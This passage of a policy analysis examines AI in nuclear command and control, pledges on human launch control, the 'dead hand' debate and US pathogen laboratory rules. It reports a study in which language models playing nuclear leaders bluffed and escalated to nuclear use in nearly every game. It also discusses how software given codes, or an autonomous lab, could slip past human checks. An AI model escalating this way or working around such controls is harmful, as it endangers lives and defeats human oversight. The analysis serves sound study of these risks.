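The accident record cannot confirm the figures either. Donnell counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused even a partial nuclear detonation. Even if these were comparable trials, they would show only, at 95% confidence, that the risk of a detonation is below about 9% per accident. Engineers instead reach 1 in a million by multiplying the failure rates of separate safety subsystems. If two subsystems each fail once in 1,000 accidents, and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million accidents.

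The low risk of losing both subsystems depends mostly on that condition. If just 1% of each subsystem's failures came from a cause that disables both, such as a flaw in a shared material, the chance of losing both would rise from 1 in a million to about 11 in a million. Better engineering of either subsystem alone would barely reduce it. Weaver says that true independence becomes harder to achieve as a design grows more complex. The new safety design also spread slowly. In 1990, more than two decades after the criteria were set, only half of the stockpile had it. The handbook now states that every American warhead meets the criteria, though not every type has every safety feature.

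### Authority, orders and detonation

"Control" of nuclear weapons covers at least three things: the authority to order their use, the ability to send a valid order, and the ability to make a weapon explode. Different people can hold each of these. An American president has the authority to order a launch but could not fire a missile personally. In 1962, a field officer who held both a weapon and its code could have detonated it without authorisation.

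| | Who holds it in the United States | Where software could matter | What software alone cannot supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to order use | The president alone | Warnings and options that shape what the president believes | Legal authority |
| Ability to send a valid order | Command posts with the codes and working links | Processing, protecting and relaying the message | A code that nobody has given it |
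| Ability to detonate | A crew, its delivery system and the weapon together | Launch and guidance computers, after the crew acts | The physical conditions of flight, or a component that has melted |

A program that guessed at the strong link's pattern would only lock the switch, and no message could make a warhead in a storage bunker register a flight through space. But the strong link checks the pattern of pulses, not whether a person sent it. If a government connected a program to the launch equipment and gave it the codes and the pattern, the link would accept the signal as readily as it would from a crew, and the missile's flight would then satisfy the other sensor. The barriers to AI at this point are the rule that a person must enter the signal and the keys and switches that need human hands. The hardware enforces a decision about who holds the codes, which people can change.

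Before software is used in American nuclear forces, the 2013 directive requires the armed services to certify that it can perform its functions safely, along with the people, procedures and equipment. This requirement is reasonable for a guidance program with fixed behaviour, but it is harder to know what would satisfy it for a model that nobody can test against every input. Donnell's argument against relying on tests is fairly strong here.

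For now, AI seems to be used mainly for the tasks in the first two rows of the table. The defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026) that nuclear operations are taking "a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, though work continues on uses such as cybersecurity for command networks. Under the always/never rule, even a defensive tool of that kind must always let genuine orders through and never let forged ones through.

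### Britain's submarines

Britain's nuclear deterrent consists of four submarines carrying Trident missiles, usually with one on patrol. No public account describes a lock that needs a code from outside the submarine. The prime minister has the authority to order a launch, and officers on board must authenticate the order, but the crew already has everything it physically needs to launch. The BBC reported in 2007 that the Royal Navy had opposed American-style locks in the 1960s, partly because they would imply that senior officers might disobey orders.

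British missile submarines can fire without codes from London. Naval pride is one argument for this, but a better one is that a surprise attack on London could kill the people who held the codes, leaving the submarines unable to fire. Each prime minister therefore writes a letter of last resort, which stays in a safe on board and tells the commander what to do if the British state has been destroyed. The safeguard against misuse is that several crew members must cooperate to fire the missiles. An intruder in the communications network could not fire them without the crew, but might trick the crew into firing with a convincing forged order.

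Another problem with the letters is that the commander has to infer from silence that his government no longer exists, when a broken transmitter could cause the same silence.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union also feared losing its leaders and built a system called Perimeter, known in the West as "Dead Hand". *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes it as semi-autonomous. Perimeter monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear attack, and if it could not reach the leadership, it automatically passed launch authority to a lower-level official who operated the system. In the table's terms, the machine transferred authority, and a person still made the final choice.

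Former Soviet officers and Western researchers supply most of the remaining detail. In the fullest account, leaders had to switch the system on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and communication links to the General Staff failed, officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear communications, insisted that people remained in the bunker and that the leadership had rejected a fully automatic version. Other Soviet veterans, in interviews in the early 1990s, described something closer to an automatic launch triggered by the sensors.

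Perimeter's existence is well established, and a commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was still on duty. It is much less clear how the system works now, because Russia has modernised its command system and has published nothing that settles whether the officers can refuse or what they would see before deciding. Yarynich's account is the most detailed, but it describes the Soviet system. Russia also has an interest in letting its enemies believe that retaliation is certain.

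That certainty is the main attraction of automation. Supporters of an AI "dead hand" argue that it would strengthen deterrence because strikes would go ahead even if part of the command system stopped working. Their reasoning is described in RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian-language report on a paper by the political scientist Nathan Orlando, who opposes the idea. The American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs such a system. Two former US officials discuss the question in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, which advertises the conclusion that Russia needs an automated chain of command and America doesn't.

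Schwartz and Horowitz worry about a more aggressive use of automation. They asked British members of parliament and the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened NATO countries with nuclear attack if they intervened. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when a computer would carry it out. A survey can't reproduce a crisis, and real leaders might doubt that the machine existed. Still, the survey identifies a reason for a state to remove its own barriers, and engineering can't prevent a state from doing so.

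### The training-tape alarm of 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, showed a massive Soviet strike on the way. The same picture appeared at other American command posts. Missile crews received a preliminary warning, fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Within about six minutes, officers had checked the satellites and radar stations directly and found that they had detected no missiles.

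The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 1981 that the apparent attack came from test data that had entered the live warning computer. Popular accounts say that someone loaded a training tape by mistake. The Air Force later built a separate site for testing.

Every barrier described above was intact that morning. The codes were secret, the crews were vetted and the strong links were closed. But if the president had believed the screens and ordered a launch, the locks would have opened as designed, because his order would have been valid. Locks can block unauthorised orders, but they can't verify whether an authorised order is a response to a real attack. The useful protection came from information from other sources, as it did with Petrov's alarm four years later.

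Some proposed uses of AI would have helped in 1979, and others might have made things worse. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) surveys several. One compares the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. Given only the test data, which simulated an attack, this tool might well have confirmed the attack. Another looks for unusual sensor readings that point to faulty equipment. It would have found nothing wrong in 1979, because the sensors were working and the fault was in the computer that combined their reports. A system that compared the summary on the screen with the raw feed from each radar could have exposed the mismatch in seconds.

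The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wants AI to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. That could give officers a better picture. But if the combined picture replaces the separate feeds, officers lose the means their predecessors used to discover the mistake. Designers could avoid this by keeping a direct line to each radar station and making crews practise using it.

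### Fail-safe reviews

No single device covers the whole path from sensor to warhead, so a government has to examine all of it from time to time. A fail-safe review is an independent examination of nuclear weapons and their warning and command systems to find ways that accident, error or unauthorised action could lead to nuclear use.

The United States held a fail-safe review in the early 1990s, when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick to lead an advisory committee on nuclear command and control. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Fail-Safe Review* reports that the government later acted on opportunities the committee had identified. The best-known change is probably the coded control on American missile submarines. Until the late 1990s, their crews could physically launch missiles without a code from outside, as British crews still can.

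Congress ordered another review in the defence act for 2022. The Biden administration announced that it would cover the safety, security and reliability of the weapons, NC3 and the warning systems, which is broad enough to include incidents like the one in 1979. The findings do not appear to be public.

In September 2026 NTI argued for a new generation of reviews that cover AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Both assumptions are less reliable for AI, which commercial firms develop outside government control. AI can also affect many nuclear systems at once without being a separate piece of hardware that an inspector can examine. NTI adds that the people who build the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators don't understand the models.

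The proposal is sensible. Judging by the 1979 alarm, such a review might begin by tracing each item on a commander's screen back to a sensor and recording every program that altered it on the way. NTI wants all nuclear-armed states to carry out reviews, but each would examine its own forces, largely in secret. A rival might learn that a review had taken place but would have to take the results on trust.

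## Promises to keep AI out of the decision to launch

The locks on nuclear weapons enforce a government's decision about who may use them, a decision the government can change. Since 2022, several nuclear-armed states have promised to leave the choice to launch to a human, however much AI they use elsewhere in their forces. None of these promises is a treaty, and some cover many more of the steps from first warning to launch than others.

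### What governments have promised

In its AI strategy, published in June 2022, the British Ministry of Defence pledged that, regardless of any use of AI in strategic systems, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times".

In the summer of 2022, the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), promising to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. That October, the Pentagon promised in its Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons.

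The word "informing" makes the American and joint promises cover much more than the launch order. If a program's reading of a radar signal is critical to what a president believes, a human has to be involved at that stage too. The British pledge is narrower as worded, because a prime minister who ordered a launch in response to a warning that no human had checked would still have political control of the weapons.

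These promises are statements of policy, which a later government can withdraw on its own. The Biden administration gave the American promise somewhat more force in October 2024, when it forbade national-security agencies to use AI in ways that remove the human from the decision to launch, but a president can also rewrite that internal order.

Extending the promise to other countries was harder. The State Department included the human-control clause in a declaration on military AI in February 2023, then dropped it from the version that other governments joined that November. A document from a conference in Seoul in September 2024 included similar wording, and about 60 governments endorsed it, but China did not.

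China accepted a shorter formula two months later. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The understanding exists only in the two governments' accounts of the meeting. It does not define human control or provide a way to check compliance, and it does not cover the information that leads up to the decision.

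Congress put a version of the promise into law in December 2024. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 makes it American policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The section applies this to the functioning of the weapons, the "validation of communications from command authorities", and the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use.

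Encode's press release *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* describes the provision as the first American law on AI in nuclear weapons systems. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, says it allows AI in early warning and strategic communications but keeps final authorisation firmly under human control. The provision's wording is weaker than this. "Should not" expresses a policy without attaching a penalty, and the requirement for human action applies to carrying out the president's decision, not to reaching it.

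In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on the possible risks of integrating AI into the command, control and communications of nuclear weapons. More than 110 states voted for it, fewer than ten voted against, and more than 40 abstained. Pravda.Ru, a Russian news site, reports that no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution and that these states objected to vague language that could restrict military development. The resolution only makes a recommendation, although Pravda.Ru describes it as prohibiting AI from starting a strike by itself. The site also says it calls for exclusive human control of nuclear command systems.

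The United States, Britain and France voted this way even though they had promised something similar in 2022. They may have preferred their own wording, which they could interpret for themselves, to a promise drafted mostly by states without nuclear weapons.

### The Shenzhen declaration

The five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) are also holding closed consultations on strategic stability and AI risks, according to Pravda.Ru, which cites the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group. States without nuclear weapons are not taking part. The talks do not appear to have produced any agreed rules.

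On 11 November 2026 the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that American, Chinese and Russian officials had spent weeks preparing a meeting of their leaders. According to Kommersant's Russian-language account of the report, *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026), the aim was an agreement to control the use of AI in the nuclear sphere.

A longer Korean account by 최, *미중러, 선전 APEC서 핵무기 AI 통제 논의, 3국 정상회담 의제 조율*, reports that officials had considered a commitment to final human control, a ban on AI-assisted cyberattacks that disrupt nuclear command, and advance notice of missile launches. Russia was wary of formal limits on AI because they might restrict its military discretion.

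The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their declaration included none of those proposals. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. Its four points cover reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, the immunity of state officials, and nuclear war. On nuclear war, the presidents reaffirmed that it "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

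The White House released its own version, *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that the national versions differ mainly in the order of the names, so it's unlikely that one government published an AI clause that another left out. The article also traces the sentence about nuclear war to Ronald Reagan's 1984 State of the Union address and a 1985 US-Soviet statement.

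The promised dialogue could still take up AI, but it has no timetable. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Vladimir Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration, and that Donald Trump said he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good. Trump's statement falls well short of the sentence Biden and Xi agreed on two years earlier, and Russia still appears to have made no comparable public promise.

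### The launch clause in the 2027 defence bill

The most restrictive American wording is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence act for 2027, which has not passed. Liang reports that the draft would prohibit using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties sought a similar ban in 2023.

This would be stronger than section 1638 because it is a prohibition, but how much it prohibits depends on what counts as using AI "for" a decision. On a broad reading, a president who relied on an AI-generated warning would be using AI for the decision. A narrower reading, in which the clause only stops a machine from making the choice, seems closer to what the committee intended. The committee left out the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in her bill. Senator Gillibrand's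 office (2026) listed nuclear command, control and communications among the "high-consequence" uses of AI, along with intelligence support for lethal targeting and military decisions made under time pressure.

The House Armed Services Committee approved a separate version in early June, as Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reported. That version would require the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons but would give it more freedom over the directive's content. Negotiators could therefore soften or drop the Senate's launch clause when they merge the two versions.

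The Senate has had trouble starting its debate on the bill. A motion to end discussion on whether to take it up failed by 50 votes to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) attributes the uncertainty over the bill mainly to disputes about total defence spending and military action against Iran. AI does not appear to be a main obstacle.

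Huber (2026) noted in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* that Congress was still negotiating the final version of the bill on 28 November. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* also treated the bill's contents as unsettled. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January, it lapses and the launch clause must be reintroduced in a new one.

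### What the promises leave open

The table compares the commitments at each stage. "Options" are the possible responses that staff or software put before a leader.

| Commitment | Legal force | Decision to launch | Early warning and options | Targeting | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2022 | Policy | Human political control | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Joint paper and US review, 2022 | Policy | Human control or a human in the loop | Covered where "critical to informing" the decision | Unclear | Covered where critical to carrying out the decision |
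| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Political understanding | Human control | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Policy stated in law | Human action to carry out the president's decision | Not named | Not named | Validation of orders |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Recommendation | AI should not start a strike by itself | Human control of command systems in general | Unclear | Human control of command systems in general |
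| Shenzhen declaration, 2026 | Political declaration | No AI content | No AI content | No AI content | No AI content |
| Senate draft for 2027 | Binding if enacted | AI prohibited | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Almost every promise covers the launch decision, which governments had little wish to hand to AI. Far fewer cover the earlier stages, where AI is already coming into use. In March 2026 the commander of American nuclear forces said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to his command's mission, for analysing large streams of data. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quotes him in the speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) and warns that the speed AI makes possible may weaken human oversight of the plans behind a decision as well as the decision itself.

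A president could keep full formal authority and still choose among options that software had selected. Suppose a program combines satellite and radar reports and displays "attack, high confidence". A planning tool then scores a dozen possible responses by how many enemy missiles each would destroy on the ground, and shows the president the top three. Waiting for confirmation destroys no missiles, so it scores zero and the president never sees it as an option. The president picks one of the three, officers authenticate the order, and crews turn their keys.

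Nobody in this story has broken the Biden–Xi understanding or section 1638, and on a narrow reading the launch would also have been lawful under the Senate's draft. The 2022 American promise might apply, because the warning and the list were critical to informing the decision. But if an officer had clicked "confirm" under each, the Pentagon could argue that a human was in the loop throughout.

Human staff also filter what a president sees, and military planners prepare nuclear options long before a crisis. But the president can ask an officer why waiting isn't on the list. A planning tool may have no record of rejecting it, because its designers effectively excluded waiting when they chose how to score the options. One remedy, which none of the promises includes, is a rule that every list must offer waiting as an option and present the evidence against the warning of an attack.

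Keeping AI out of early warning altogether could be a mistake too. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude. If it works, officers will have fewer false alarms to judge. Agahi adds that recognising a missile is different from recognising an attack, which requires political and military context that AI may lack.

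### Language models in simulated crises

If a government did ask a language model for options, the advice might depend heavily on how the government described the crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how models behave under the pressure of a crisis. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against one another in 21 games.

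In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose both a public signal and an action. The two did not have to match, so a model could bluff. Actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and accidents sometimes made an action more escalatory than the model had intended. Some games were open-ended, and others had a deadline.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). All-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to give in to its opponent, even when it was losing. They responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

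Pravda.Ru reports the 95% figure as the share of scenarios in which models resorted to "nuclear blackmail or escalation". This description is looser than Payne's result, and neither version gives the probability that an AI adviser would cause a nuclear war. Even if the 21 games were independent trials of a single setup, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 76% to almost 100%. That range would apply only to that setup, in which the models played heads of state, there were no human players for comparison, and no real lives were at stake. Human players might also have used the weapons often in the same game.

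A simulation is better at showing that a behaviour is possible and what triggers it, so the deadline result seems the most useful part of Payne's work. A ministry that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games might have concluded that the model was cautious, and then used it in a crisis where missiles would land in 20 minutes. Newer models may behave differently, but a government would have to test them under time pressure to find out.

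### Checking a promise about software

Arms control has traditionally relied on things that states can count. Satellites can photograph missile silos and submarines in port. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons until it expired in February 2026, also allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases. A program that recommends a nuclear strike has no distinctive physical form to count. It fits on an ordinary server, and its owner can copy, hide or replace it in minutes.

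Access to the code would not solve the problem, because an inspector would also need proof that the same code was running in the bunker and that nobody would change it the next day. The behaviour of a large neural network is also hard to infer from its parameters. Even a state that was keeping its promise would have a legitimate reason to refuse access, since handing over its warning software might show an enemy how to deceive the system.

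Physically separating AI from launch systems is more promising because an inspector can look for a cable between them. Pravda.Ru describes proposals to isolate launch systems from networks that run analytical AI, with "two-key" mechanical authentication. If the only route between the two networks is a person who reads a screen and operates a switch, the AI can't send a launch signal. Other states could verify this only by entering some of the most secret rooms in the country, and even then there could be a second cable in a room they weren't shown. Separation still protects the state that installs it, even if other states can't verify it.

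The same proposals include one-way data links, or "data diodes", from intelligence systems to command centres. In a typical design, one end of an optical fibre has a transmitter and no receiver, so data physically can't flow back. Such a link would stop an analytical AI from reading anything in the command centre, and stop an intruder from stealing data through that connection. But false warnings could still reach the commander, and their effect on the commander's judgement is a more serious worry here than the secrecy of the command centre.

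States could also agree on shared test standards. For example, they might publish a common set of simulated false alarms, including test data entering a live system and sunlight reflecting off clouds. Each state could then test its own software in private, without revealing its algorithms. Rivals would have to trust the reported scores, and developers could tune their software to the published cases. But the tests would still help an honest government find faults in its own system, which may be their main value.

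The least demanding promise is to notify the other side of incidents. Under a 1971 agreement, Washington and Moscow must notify each other at once if their warning systems detect unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar clause could cover AI that produces a false warning or sends an unauthorised message. But an officer would have to admit a weakness to an adversary, perhaps during a crisis, and the adversary might suspect a trick.

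Governments don't always observe simpler customs. 최 reports that in July 2026 China tested a missile from a nuclear-powered submarine without giving other countries the usual notice. Heather Williams, a nuclear-policy researcher quoted in the same article, considered launch notification the most realistic area for a practical agreement at Shenzhen, but the leaders didn't announce one.

The best reason to believe the promises may be that leaders want to keep control of their own weapons. A president gains little from a machine that can start a war without his permission. This reason is weaker if he expects to be killed before he can order a launch.

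### The case for an automatic response

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that fast and stealthy missiles were shrinking the time a president had to detect an attack, decide and respond. If it became too short, an enemy might hope to destroy the American leadership before it could order retaliation. They proposed considering an AI system with predetermined responses that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces" quickly enough to remove that hope.

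The proposal keeps some human involvement, because a president would choose the responses in advance. This resembles a captain checking the area and then switching on an automatic gun, and by that standard the system might satisfy a promise of human control over the "decision". But a president who set the rules years earlier would know nothing about the crisis in which the machine applied them, whereas the captain can see the sea around his ship that day. The 2022 promise of a human in the loop for both informing and executing the decision would rule the system out.

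Whether it would make war less likely depends on how often it failed. Let $a_0$ be the yearly probability of a surprise attack without the system, $a_1$ the probability with it, and $f$ the yearly probability that it launches by mistake. If both outcomes are equally bad, the system reduces the danger only when

$$f < a_0 - a_1.$$

Suppose automating the decision to launch halves the risk of attack from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 2,000. For the total risk to fall, the machine must launch by mistake less than once in 2,000 years. Showing this from experience alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 6,000 years without a mistaken launch. Engineers could instead argue from the design that the failure rate is low, but they would need to know how a learning system would respond to inputs nobody had foreseen.

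A state could lower $f$ by making the machine wait until it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, as the Soviet Perimeter system did according to the fullest account of it. That machine would act more slowly than Lowther and McGiffin wanted, and it doesn't obviously need AI. The United States also has missile submarines at sea that could retaliate after a surprise attack, so it can wait. Their argument would be stronger for a state whose weapons were all in known locations, or if submarines became easy to find. Their proposal was unpopular even among enthusiasts for military AI. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre at the time, said that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause.

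Schwartz and Horowitz examine how a state could use automation to coerce another, which they regard as dangerous. A threat against another nuclear power is usually hard to make convincing, because carrying it out would invite retaliation and break a strong norm against nuclear use. If the threatened state would gain $V$ by intervening in a war and lose $C$ in a nuclear attack, it should back down only when it puts the probability of attack above $V/C$. If the loss is 50 times the gain, the threshold is 2%. A leader who could change his mind at the last moment might not persuade the other state that the risk was that high, but he might if he handed the decision to a machine he couldn't stop.

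The survey experiments about Estonia, in which automation made a Russian threat more persuasive, were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their hypotheses and methods beforehand. One sample was drawn from British members of parliament and two from the British public. The comparison group read a more ambiguous threat without automation. The experiments didn't measure how often an automated system would go wrong.

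A state that wanted to threaten its rivals with an automated launch system would have to prove that the system existed and that nobody could turn it off. Its rivals can't inspect the software, so this would be about as hard as proving that it had no such system. The state would at least have a strong reason to publicize the system. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret for years, so a state that says nothing about an automated launch system may still have one. A government that used AI only to rank the president's options would have no such reason for publicity, and other states might never learn of it.

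## Virus laboratories: licences for people, pathogens and rooms

A government can inspect the laboratories on its own territory, whereas rival states can't inspect each other's launch software. In the United States, federal officials register the sites that hold the most dangerous pathogens and vet everyone with access to those pathogens. It is less clear how these rules apply to software that sends commands to a robot.

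### Biosafety and biosecurity

Laboratories distinguish biosafety from biosecurity, much as industrial plants distinguish safety from security. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines biosafety as the practices, controls and containment that reduce the risk of unintentional exposure or release. Biosecurity protects dangerous agents, and related materials and information, against theft, misuse and intentional release.

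Biosafety deals with accidents, such as a torn glove, while biosecurity deals with deliberate acts, such as the theft of a vial. An AI planner could cause the same spill through its own error or because an intruder changed its instructions, as with a valve in a chemical plant.

### The four biosafety levels

The levels come from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a federal manual by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each level includes the precautions of the one below and adds more.

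| Level | Typical agents | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Microbes not known to make healthy adults ill | Basic hygiene and work on an open bench |
| BSL-2 | Agents of moderate hazard, such as salmonella | Restricted entry during work, staff trained to handle pathogens, ventilated cabinets for tasks that splash or create fine droplets |
| BSL-3 | Agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as tuberculosis | Cabinets for all open work, two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inward |
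| BSL-4 | Agents that often kill and usually have no treatment or vaccine, such as Marburg virus | Sealed cabinets or air-supplied suits, an isolated zone, a shower on leaving, filtered exhaust |

Nearly all of these precautions keep the pathogen inside the room and away from people. A robot that does the pipetting may well improve biosafety, because fewer people handle the liquid. But the biosafety level does not depend on who or what writes the robot's instructions.

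The manual is guidance, and a laboratory does not break the law merely by departing from it, but other rules give it some legal force. Laboratories that hold select agents must write a biosafety plan sufficient to contain those agents, and they "should consider" the manual when they do. Under that wording, a laboratory could defend a different method if it contained the agent equally well.

NIH also attaches conditions to its grants. Its current guidelines cover work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. In August 2026 it proposed a broader replacement (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026) that would also cover natural pathogens and apply to all such research at any institution that takes NIH money. NIH's comparison of the two texts (2026) shows that institutions would have to report any incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, including potential exposures. The agency was still considering the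 draft in late November.

These conditions don't apply to companies that take no federal money. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) says that federal policy generally doesn't cover privately funded research unless it involves select agents. Such a company could therefore let an AI model run experiments on tuberculosis bacteria, which are not select agents, without asking a federal biosafety committee.

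### How the Select Agent Program works

The program applies to listed agents and toxins. The regulations, published online as eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, name 36 that threaten human health and another eight that threaten both people and animals. Separate lists cover agents that threaten only animals or plants. The regulations also cover genetically modified versions. The list changes slowly. The government added the virus that causes SARS only in 2012, years after Southern Research's robots had begun working with it.

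A laboratory needs a certificate of registration before it can possess, use or transfer any listed agent. The certificate covers one physical location, named agents and specified activities, for up to three years. To change any of these, the laboratory must apply for an amendment and wait for approval. It must also appoint a Responsible Official, who has authority to enforce the rules and inspects the registered rooms every year.

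Each person with access then needs individual approval. The FBI conducts a security risk assessment, checking for legal disqualifications, such as a serious criminal conviction, and for suspected links to terrorism or foreign intelligence. Approval lasts up to three years. Because the assessment doesn't measure skill, the regulations separately require suitable education, training or experience.

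In 2012 officials created a stricter class, Tier 1, for agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or comparable damage (Federal Register, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review*, 2012). Anthrax, Ebola and smallpox are in this class. The laboratory must assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep monitoring it afterwards, partly through colleagues' reports. It also needs at least three physical barriers. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, or the barriers must hold until they do. Anyone with unescorted access to smallpox also needs a Top Secret clearance.

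Laboratories keep an inventory, and they audit everything in long-term storage when a collection moves, when a lead scientist arrives or leaves, and after a theft or loss. Federal inspectors can visit without notice and can suspend or revoke a registration, in which case the laboratory must stop work at once and secure its stocks. A violation can bring a civil fine of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and unregistered possession is punishable by up to five years in prison.

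### Reviewing the experiment itself

A vetted scientist in a registered room could still propose an experiment too dangerous to do anywhere. The select-agent regulations require separate federal approval for a few kinds of experiment, including some that would make an agent resistant to drugs. A different set of rules, tied mainly to federal funding, covers other dangerous experiments.

In May 2024 the government published a policy on dual-use research, which others could readily misuse, and on pathogens enhanced in ways that might let them cause a pandemic. Scientists had to check whether their own proposals fell into either category. According to NIH, a committee at their institution helped them write an assessment of risks and benefits and, where needed, a plan to reduce the risks, which NIH had to approve before work began.

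That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order calling for a replacement within 120 days. The order also directed agencies to stop paying for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful, for instance by helping it spread. NIH (2025) announced in June that it would end support for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight. It suspended support for the rest "at least until implementation of the new policy", in wording the University of Maine passed on to its researchers.

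The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It permanently bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research. If a project might produce one of the prohibited results, an independent federal body must review it and advise that it can proceed without producing one. The lead scientist must state in writing whether the proposal meets either definition, and the institution certifies the answer. Both can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years if the statement is false.

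The federal body may audit up to 25% of the statements that a project is harmless. If it audited a random 25%, a scientist who wrongly cleared one project would have a 25% chance of having that statement audited, and one who wrongly cleared four would have a 68% chance of having at least one audited.

The new definition depends on an experiment's likely results instead of a fixed list of agents, which helps it cover organisms nobody has made before. It is also harder to apply, because a project counts as potentially dangerous if experts would expect a prohibited result with "non-trivial likelihood", and two committees could reasonably disagree about whether a project meets that test. Some scientists who favour tighter regulation worry that the vague wording will complicate the rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

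The new review system does not yet appear to be in operation. The policy abolished the 2024 rules, but the suspension, which is stricter than the review that will replace it, stays in force until agencies have issued guidance and set up the reviews. The policy sets two deadlines for the guidance, 120 days in one passage (17 November 2026) and 180 days in another (16 January 2027). In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of policy changes for its researchers, still described potentially dangerous NIH projects as paused.

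The policy gives AI little attention. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy calls for officials to monitor AI but doesn't ban its use in hazardous projects. Purely computational research, even when it designs new biological agents, is exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to physically produce a dangerous design.

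This dividing line works if a person writes a proposal between the design and the experiment. In an autonomous laboratory, software can design a variant, have a robot test it, and use the result to design the next one within a single approved project, so no new proposal marks the point where computation becomes laboratory work. The lead scientist would still have a duty to keep evaluating the research, but would have to notice the change unprompted.

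### Does a program have "access"?

The select-agent regulations allow only approved individuals to have access to an agent. An individual has access if he possesses the agent, for example through the "ability to carry, use, or manipulate" it, or if he could gain possession of it.

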